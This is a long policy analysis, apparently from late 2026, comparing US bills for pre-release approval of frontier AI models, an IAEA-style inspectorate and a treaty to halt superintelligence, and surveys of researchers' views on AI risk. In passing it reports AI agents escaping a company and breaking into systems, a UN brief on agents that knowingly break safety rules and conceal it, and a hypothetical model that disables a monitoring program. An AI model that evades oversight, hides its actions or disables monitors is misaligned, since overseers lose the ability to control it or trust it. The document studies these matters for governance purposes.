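For the same reason, a weak agency does more harm under prior approval. CAISI had completed about two evaluations a month by May 2026. If developers submitted five models a month to an office of that size, the backlog would grow by three a month and reach 36 in a year, and most of the delayed models would be safe. Congress could set a deadline for each decision, but it would have to choose what happened if the office missed it. If a missed deadline counted as approval, the burden of proof would return to the government whenever the office fell behind.

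The SAFE AI Act covers internal deployment, so it would also apply to unreleased models like the one behind most of the July attack. But a model can cause harm earlier, while its developer is still training or testing it. A regulator would need some access during those stages, which evaluators working inside the company could provide.

At least one large technology company, Microsoft, now accepts part of this approach. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release and for a debate about whether some capabilities should be off-limits. Requiring tests is weaker than requiring approval, and Microsoft can afford compliance more easily than a small rival can.

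Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders's September bill would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. No proof could exempt a superintelligent system from the ban, so the only argument about evidence would be over whether a particular model counts as superintelligent.

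### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy proposal published in November, concentrates on the standard for approval. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would together define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The system is modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. The agencies would have six months to publish levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

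Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to models and facilities, and would check during a model's development that its safeguards matched its hazard level. The framework limits them to national security and keeps them out of content moderation and business decisions. Military AI would need documented risk assessments and independent tests before use. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil liability.

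Hazard levels would make the burden of proof easier to manage. A biologist who wants to work with Ebola does not have to argue about the probability of an escape, because the level of laboratory the virus requires is already settled. Developers and officials would still argue about which level a model belonged to, but that is a narrower question than whether its benefits outweigh its risks. The levels could also require more proof for worse dangers. However, the framework does not specify who could stop a model whose developer refused to install the safeguards, so that power would have to come from one of the other proposals.

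### The draft that Anthropic circulated

Anthropic, which had publicly supported federal regulation, was meanwhile showing a few congressional offices its own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. The bill would therefore seem not to let the government block a model for helping someone make a chemical weapon.

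Independent evaluators would periodically examine developers and their frontier models. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but need no license, so the government would not check their competence in advance, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would. The developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Such a rule would not have removed the credit rating agencies' incentive to be lenient, because they lost business by being strict even though nobody paid them for a particular rating. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of one of the listed kinds would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

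The department would then have to go to court to stop the model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington would decide. The draft would also override some state laws on AI.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates reacted badly to the draft and that some told reporters they were "viscerally angry". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Whether it would depends on how far the draft would displace powers such as the June export controls, which needed no judge's permission. Hashim also feared that Congress would pass something weak and then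 consider the subject closed, which is plausible because Congress rarely returns quickly to a subject it has just legislated on.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a public post. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the post and answers it. Cimino wrote that policymakers had asked what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic would like to see in law. He said some ideas, such as those in Amodei's essay on pacing, were too new to put into legislative language. Anthropic also told reporters that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

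Mowshowitz was not persuaded, because a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it would settle for. Cimino's explanation reasonably explains why the draft left out Amodei's ideas on pacing, which he had only just published, but it explains less well the terms the draft did contain. Its requirements of imminent danger and a court hearing, its short list of dangers and its use of unlicensed evaluators each make it harder to stop a model, and Anthropic chose to combine them.

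The proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who decides | When | What must be shown | Who must show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Introduced bill, no vote | Nobody can refuse a developer that cooperates | Before release | Participation and delivery of requested materials | Developer |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Introduced bill | Homeland Security | During an emergency | An emergency, such as loss of control | Government |
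| Senate talks (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | No published text | Government, with a challenge in federal court | Before release | Reasonable steps against catastrophe | Mostly the developer, as reported |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Discussion draft | Commerce Secretary | Before internal or external deployment | Compliance with government standards | Mostly the developer |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Introduced bill | New regulator in Commerce | Before release | Whatever approval requires | Developer |
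| Anthropic's draft | Private draft, under revision | Federal judge | Before or after release | Foreseeable, imminent risk of a listed kind | Government |

### One ambiguous model under three designs

Suppose a company finishes a model in March and plans to release it on April 1. Evaluators have run an uplift study on laboratory skills that would help someone make a pathogen. Eight of 40 volunteers succeeded without the model, and 14 of 40 succeeded with it. The rise from 20% to 35% looks worrying but could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +34 percentage points. In a separate test, the model switched off a monitoring program in three of 200 runs, and nobody knows why.

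Under the SAFE AI Act, the result would depend on the exact wording of the government's standard. If the company had to show that its model raised the success rate by less than 10 points, it would fail, because the study cannot rule out a rise of 34. Even if the model were in truth no help at all, the company would need roughly

7.85 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.10² ≈ 250

people in each group for an 80% chance of showing that. Recruiting 500 volunteers might push the release back to late summer. If the standard required only "no statistically significant uplift", the same model could go on sale on April 1, and companies would learn to run small studies that rarely find anything. An official drafting that sentence could move the burden of proof without Congress noticing.

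Under S. 2938, the company would hand over the model and its test results, and the Energy Department would run classified tests. Even if the department's report concluded that the model probably does help novices, the company could still release it on April 1 as long as it had answered every request. Officials would know more about the danger than under either of the other designs, and they could warn Congress, but they could delay the release only by continuing to ask for material.

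Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would first have to decide whether the findings amounted to an imminent risk. A difference that might be due to chance would hardly qualify, so the evaluator would probably report nothing to the government. If it did report, the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge, and the company's statistician would point to the same confidence interval. The model would very likely go on sale on time and remain on sale.

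The strict version of the SAFE AI Act makes users wait about five months longer for the model if it is harmless, but the other two designs allow its release even if it is dangerous.

### Would officials abuse the power?

A government able to stop any model could punish a company for its politics. This is an argument for involving a judge, and Anthropic's critics pay too little attention to it. The company has reason to worry about such punishment. It asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

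The courts have disagreed on whether that was lawful. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes the rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

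The fear that officials would use a power to stop models for political ends is therefore realistic, and a right to go to court is only a partial remedy. Every developer that updates its models can influence them, so the reasoning that the majority accepted could apply to almost any AI company. Judges usually defer to the government on national security, so Congress would be wise to write narrow grounds into any law that lets officials stop a model. The case differs from a ban on release, however, because the Pentagon was acting partly as a customer choosing its suppliers. A court might examine an order that took a product away from everyone more closely.

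The lack of a law on stopping models does not protect companies, because the government can use existing powers, as the Pentagon and the officials who imposed the June export controls did. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes the Trump administration as regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria", and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect put the current practice into law. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House's testing framework was still secret in September. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reports that advocacy groups wrote to demand the criteria and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them.

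A company cannot easily prove that officials treated it unfairly if it does not know the rules they applied to anyone else. Published hazard levels and written reasons for each decision would help. The best arrangement is probably to let an official suspend a model immediately for a short time and require a judge to review the evidence within days. Anthropic's draft would make the government wait for a judge before suspending a model, while a company could wait up to 45 days to see a judge under the FRONTIER Act's July text.

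Anthropic's draft would let a judge, who is independent of the president, decide, but only if the Commerce Department brought a case. The president can fire the secretaries of Commerce and Homeland Security, who would hold the power under several of the other proposals, and could also fire the head of Sanders's new department. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax could therefore leave the power unused, and the courts can do much less about a failure to act than about an order that goes too far.

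### What has moved since

On October 7, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for a federal framework that includes a role for federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators still planned to override stronger state laws, but by December the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would all leave those laws in place. The White House has set December 31 as the deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors.

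Like the original FRONTIER Act, the introduced bills lapse on January 3, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, which Democrats will control. Of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare, only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. Its emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the president signed it in March 2027, developers would not have to meet most of its requirements until September 2028.

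## An international agency or a treaty

If one country forbids its companies to train more capable models, companies elsewhere can continue, and the ban may only delay the danger a little. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the most advanced Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

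Suppose two rival countries put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if both race, 8% if only one stops, and 1% if both stop. A country that stops alone reduces the risk by only two percentage points and gives its rival the lead. Stopping together reduces the risk by nine points, and neither falls behind. Both governments might therefore want a joint halt and still keep racing, because neither can tell whether the other has stopped.

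An international scientific panel could get governments to agree on how large the risks are, an inspectorate could check what each country is doing, and a treaty organization could prohibit the most dangerous work. As of late 2026, there are scientific panels on AI, but no inspectorate and no treaty that limits AI training.

### Two scientific assessments

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members come from every region and serve as individuals, not as government delegates. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the EU's scientific panel, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel summarizes existing research but does not prescribe policies, and it cannot require companies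 to hand over documents or models.

The panel first met on March 3, 2026, and published a preliminary report on July 1. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety. It also raises the dilemma that clear evidence may come too late to act on, which Ziosi and colleagues described in California. The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) highlights the finding that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. At that rate it grows roughly three- to eightfold in a year, so an annual report would be badly out of date by the time the next one appeared.

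The panel also publishes shorter briefs. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the first, on the intrusion at Hugging Face, on September 21. Researchers had long warned that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The panel found that all three had now occurred together in a real system. The immediate lesson it drew was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety rules and conceal what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring. The brief came out two months after OpenAI's disclosure, which is fast for a UN body.

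Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the July report defines AI without mentioning the people who design and train it, and warns that governments may repeat this omission in their policies. The criticism applies less to the September brief, which traces the danger to training methods and missing precautions. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, raises a longer-lasting problem in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke argues that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, that scientists need freedom from political influence, and that panels lose their authority when they fail to balance the two. The American vote against the panel's members suggests that the panel will have the most trouble persuading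 the United States, whose companies lead the field.

The International AI Safety Report is older and narrower than the UN report. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and Bengio chairs this one too. About 100 experts wrote the first full edition, published in January 2025, with advice from a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. A second edition followed in February 2026. The report focuses on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and how well the safeguards work, so it is more useful than the UN report to an official who has to judge a frontier model. But no UN resolution backs it, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides its staff. Like the UN panel, it makes no policy recommendations.

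Either assessment could help rival governments agree that a race is dangerous, but they would still need another way to find out whether the other side is secretly training a larger model.

### How nuclear inspectors work

People who want an AI inspectorate usually have the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in mind. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept the agency's inspections of all their nuclear material.

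1. The country declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of every plant that handles it.
2. Plant operators record each delivery, shipment and loss, and count their stock at regular intervals.
3. Inspectors compare these records with what they find. They weigh and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras behind to cover the time between visits.
4. The agency calculates how much material is missing, and judges the gap against the amount needed for a bomb, which it puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium.
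5. Inspectors look for undeclared activity. Countries that have accepted a further agreement, the Additional Protocol, must let them visit other sites at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material.
6. If a country cannot explain a discrepancy, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The calculation in step 4 is simple bookkeeping:

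missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The same kind of accounting would work for AI chips. Suppose a data center starts the year with 50,000 chips, receives 10,000 and ships out 5,000. It should have 55,000, so if inspectors count 54,700, 300 are missing. Plutonium can't be measured perfectly, and some of it sticks to pipes, but chips can carry serial numbers, so honest records should match the count exactly. By the same arithmetic as earlier, the 300 missing chips could perform about 10^24 operations in 100 days.

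Inspectors would have to check what chips are doing as well as count them, because a chip can sit in its declared place and run a forbidden job. They would need to find out whether it was training a new model or answering users' questions with an old one. Step 5 has the weakest counterpart. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, notes that chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive, and that a nuclear program has nothing comparable to the release of a trained model's weights. Someone can copy the weights onto a storage device and carry them away.

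### The agency's failures and successes

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" also stress its limits. Some critics point out that the IAEA has often struggled to enforce its own rules.

In the 1980s Iraq worked secretly on a bomb, partly at a site that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited regularly. They checked the material Iraq had declared, and learned the extent of the secret work only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency did better in North Korea, where its inspectors noticed in 1992 that the plutonium figures were inconsistent. Its board referred the case to the UN Security Council the next year, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq's case led to the Additional Protocol, which allows wider searches. Better inspection would not have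 helped much with North Korea, because other governments knew of the problem but could not agree on an effective response.

The system has still probably done some good. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Alliances, cost and the treaty's promise of civilian nuclear technology also helped keep the number down. Speed is the more troubling difference for AI. Governments had 13 years between the report on North Korea and its first nuclear test, whereas a large training run might take 100 days.

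Another difference is who accepts inspection. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognizes do not have to open all their facilities to the IAEA, which mostly checks countries without nuclear weapons. An AI inspectorate that exempted the United States and China would miss nearly all the frontier developers. The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow are therefore better precedents. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors monitored a Soviet missile factory from outside its gates for years, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Baker, in one of the studies Hatz reviewed, concludes that checking an AI treaty might be no harder than checking these agreements was, provided governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance.

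A proposed agreement can also fail because of its terms. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is also in Hatz's review, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible two decades later only because each superpower could by then destroy the other and both gained from limiting the number of nuclear-armed states. American and Chinese leaders do not yet have a comparable shared view of AI.

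### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Senator Sanders's bill would permanently ban its development in the United States. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, worked out what a temporary worldwide ban would require. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and think nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe.

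The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other powers. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. The main limits would apply to the computation used in a training run. The chip numbers and costs below use the same assumptions as the $140 million training run described earlier.

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft | Chips needed at the top of the range, over 100 days | Approximate cost |
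|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring | 3 | $14,000 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | 290 | $1.4 million |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited | – | – |

Members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and move all sizable groups into monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, the leading AI chips of the 2022 generation, outside these facilities. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of the checking and allow a wider range of uses.

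The draft would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could still use existing models and develop specialized systems such as self-driving cars. The ban would last until the field of alignment had a record of success over several years and governments had controls against misuse, which could take decades.

Enforcement begins with diplomacy, export controls and economic sanctions. If a country kept working toward superintelligence, the others could "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project by other means. This wording seems to allow sabotage, and perhaps military force. Hatz describes a related proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the great powers would deter one another from seeking superintelligence by threatening each other's AI infrastructure. Such a threat might restrain a small country, but using it against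 the United States or China would risk nuclear war. The more credible penalty for either of them is that the other would also stop observing the agreement.

### Why the limits are below today's models

The ban on runs above 10^24 operations would have covered models that developers had already published in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. California's law starts at 10^26, which is 100 times the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs, and setting the limit too high could be fatal.

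Low limits make violations harder to spot. The 29,000 chips needed for a run of 10^26 operations would draw about 40 megawatts, including cooling, as much as some 34,000 American homes. Satellites and electricity records would probably reveal them. A run just above the draft's limit would need about 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts, and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. Inspectors would therefore have to know where small groups of chips were, which explains the 16-chip rule. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, or two if they used less precise arithmetic.

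A low limit also leaves room for mistakes. Suppose a government hides 1,000 chips from inspectors and runs them for a year. Each completes about 1.26 × 10^22 useful operations in that time, so together they perform

1,000 × 1.26 × 10^22 = 1.26 × 10^25,

which is well over the limit but only an eighth of 10^26. To reach 10^26 in a year, the government would have to hide about 8,000 chips, at a cost of some $250 million. If inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies had a 10% chance of finding the site each month, it would survive the whole year undetected with a probability of 0.9^12, or about 28%. A cautious government might not take that chance, but one that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance probably would.

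### Hidden chips, better algorithms and public weights

Finding the existing chips would be the hardest part of the inspectors' work. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, power consumption, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. They reject voluntary registration because some owners would refuse, and because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. In 2025 they thought that governments probably had no large secret facilities, but expected this to change once governments understood how superintelligence would affect their power. Every year of delay therefore adds chips for inspectors to find, and perhaps sites built to evade them.

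Better algorithms would undermine the limits even if every chip were under watch. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate a run of 10^24 operations would match one of today's runs of 10^26 after

ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

The 16-chip allowance would have to shrink to a single chip in about two and a half years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is practical and consider morally wrong. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

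This is why they would restrict research. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, so intelligence agencies could track them and inspectors could interview them. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only known methods, since an unfamiliar technique would be a sign of forbidden research. But a small team with few chips can come up with a good idea, and AI can now do some of the team's work. METR thought AI accounted for most of the recent speedup at Anthropic. If models can do most of a researcher's job, a secret project could need only a handful of people, and watching the experts would reveal much less.

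A treaty could not recall published weights, such as DeepSeek's, and neither could a shutdown order. The draft concentrates on new training because its limits are meant to take effect before anybody has built a model that is catastrophically dangerous to run. Once such a model existed, or once models could do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would also have to control how models are used, which Scher and colleagues concede would be more intrusive. They thought their draft would have been technically sufficient in 2025. The OpenAI escapes and the faster progress at Anthropic suggest that a treaty signed in 2027 would already need controls on the most capable existing models.

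### Distrust, concentrated power and lost benefits

The usual objection is that the United States and China do not trust each other enough to sign such a treaty. The draft is meant to work without trust, since each could use its own intelligence agencies to check on the other. Inspections would still expose commercial and military secrets. In a study of nuclear safety cooperation summarized by Hatz, Ding found that countries shared simple safety technology fairly easily but needed a lot of trust to share complex technology, because explaining it gave away sensitive information. Inspectors would learn little if they only counted chips, but might learn a great deal if they had to establish what each chip was doing.

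American export controls make this harder. The draft relies on new chips being fairly easy to track, because few companies can make advanced ones. But restricting sales to China has given Chinese buyers a reason to obtain chips secretly and Chinese industry a reason to build its own supply chain. A treaty that offered China legal access to monitored chips could reverse some of that, though Scher and colleagues admit that the American government would have to give up part of its lead.

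A treaty would also concentrate power. Two governments would decide what the rest of the world could build, and their security services would keep lists of researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that on the present course between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, with far less public oversight. This is a good answer for people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who doubt it will arrive, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, would see only the new surveillance. Other countries also have reason to resent a two-member council. At a conference in Shanghai in July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Some of the proposals in Hatz's review would offer countries without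 advanced AI a share of its benefits in return for restraint, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with nuclear power.

Lost benefits are the objection that Amodei's argument about cures would support. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose that continued progress would prevent a tenth of those deaths, which is optimistic, and that the treaty delayed it by 20 years. The delay would cost

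6 million × 20 = 120 million lives.

That equals 1.5% of the 8 billion people alive, so the halt would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the probability of extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points. People who put the risk at 10% should accept even a halt that causes a great many deaths, provided it works. If a treaty stopped the cautious developers but not a secret military project, the cures would be lost and the risk might not fall at all. The case for the treaty therefore depends mainly on how well inspectors could verify compliance.

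Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that if the chips were left intact, a country could start a huge training run soon after it left the treaty or the treaty collapsed. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend the delay to a decade or more, but would sacrifice most of the uses of AI that people already value. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips and rely on inspection, and suggest that governments start with smaller measures to build confidence.

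### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has proposed limits on training. They have resumed talks, having agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a new round on AI safety. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) supported the talks as a way for Washington to learn about China's advances and weaknesses.

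In July China founded an organization of its own. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the body is based in Shanghai and aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Its founders include Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, but not the United States. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as a push to shape the rules outside the UN system, although Guterres attended the signing. President Xi Jinping also promised thousands of training places for people from developing countries. The organization's aims fall far short of inspection or prohibition, and China is the only founder that is a leading developer of frontier models.

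The Business Times' *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) reports that Xi, visiting Washington in late September, urged that AI stay under human control, while President Trump resisted curbs. The two governments still agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using what *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) describes as Trump's term for AI in general. The Chinese text uses "AI Dialogue". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two militaries will also sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

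If agents that had escaped from an American company broke into Chinese hospitals, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack, and a quick call through the incident channel could prevent retaliation. But the American official making the call would have to know what had happened, and in July OpenAI itself took about a week to find out. The channel will work much better if both countries also require their developers to report escapes promptly.

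Trump opposed stronger measures on November 19, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, but accounts of his words differ. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports the phrase as "globalist regulation". The second version would allow strict American rules, and it fits Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Under either version, he would reject a treaty body with power over American companies. He also said that AI had some bad elements and needed careful handling.

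Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Describing the agreement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this will work. An outsider would have great difficulty checking compliance, because even a commander who approves every target a machine suggests within two seconds would count as involved.

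Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had again tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. As long as that is American policy, a treaty that requires giving up the lead has little chance.

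China's public position is more favorable to international rules, though it also suits a country that is behind in AI. In November, the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led body, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which shows what Chinese experts and companies are prepared to support. Its contributors included people from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, and one of its three leaders was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs the EU's scientific panel. The report calls for countries to coordinate their safety evaluations, verify commitments and share incident reports. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. It also calls for developers to set capability thresholds in advance and keep the option of shutting a system down. But it treats catastrophic risk as a subject for further study, excludes military AI, and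 does not represent the Chinese government.

Shared methods for evaluation and incident reporting are the most likely next step because they would not require either country to slow down. They would also give officials some practice in checking each other's claims, which any later limit on training would require. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue.

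## The claim that expert warnings do not reach the public

Many campaigners think voters would demand limits on AI training if they knew what experts fear. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that began work in the Netherlands in 2021, exists largely for this reason. It defines existential risk as the risk of extinction or of another disaster from which humanity could never recover. The group thinks the public debate is badly informed, so it brings researchers together with journalists and policymakers and writes opinion articles for newspapers. In its first year it counted only seven articles by others on existential risk and AI in the Dutch national press.

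The argument behind this work has four premises:

1. AI experts see a grave risk of catastrophe or extinction.
2. The public does not know this.
3. The media and other bodies that shape opinion fail to pass the warnings on.
4. An informed public would get governments to impose oversight.

Warnings have spread widely since 2021, and the most doubtful step now is the one from public knowledge to government action.

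### What AI researchers say when asked

Campaigners often quote a 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean answer of 14.4% for the next 100 years, but individual answers ranged from about zero to near certainty. A minority of very high answers pulled the mean above the median, which was 5%.

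Small changes in wording affected the result. Some respondents were asked only about disasters caused by people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%, higher than the median for disasters with any cause. The two medians are inconsistent, because a disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than a disaster with any cause. The researchers were probably guessing, as anyone would have to, and the more specific description led to higher guesses.

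The survey may also have attracted people who were already worried. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part after reading the questions. Some questions told respondents to assume that somebody would eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Roughly 14% of the about 20,000 people Grace and colleagues invited responded, so others may have declined for the same reason.

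A much lower figure circulated in 2026. Nature published an article in April on whether warnings of AI doom were realistic, and Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) summarized the survey behind it. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London, reports the survey. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers. The response rate was 7.6%, and they analyzed 4,260 replies. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation.

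The blog's headline does not follow from this. Respondents could name only one worry, and no worry reached 11%, so the same reasoning would imply that almost 90% of AI researchers are unconcerned about malicious use. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might name misinformation because it is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted alignment and control (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 8.4%, because one answer could fall into several categories.

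Other results in the same survey are stronger evidence against the view that experts are alarmed. Only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows a similar pattern in the United States, where 73% of experts but only 23% of the public are positive about AI's effect on jobs. Experts are more optimistic than the public about AI's ordinary effects. They could still fear a small chance of extinction, but telling the public what the average expert thinks would not alarm anyone.

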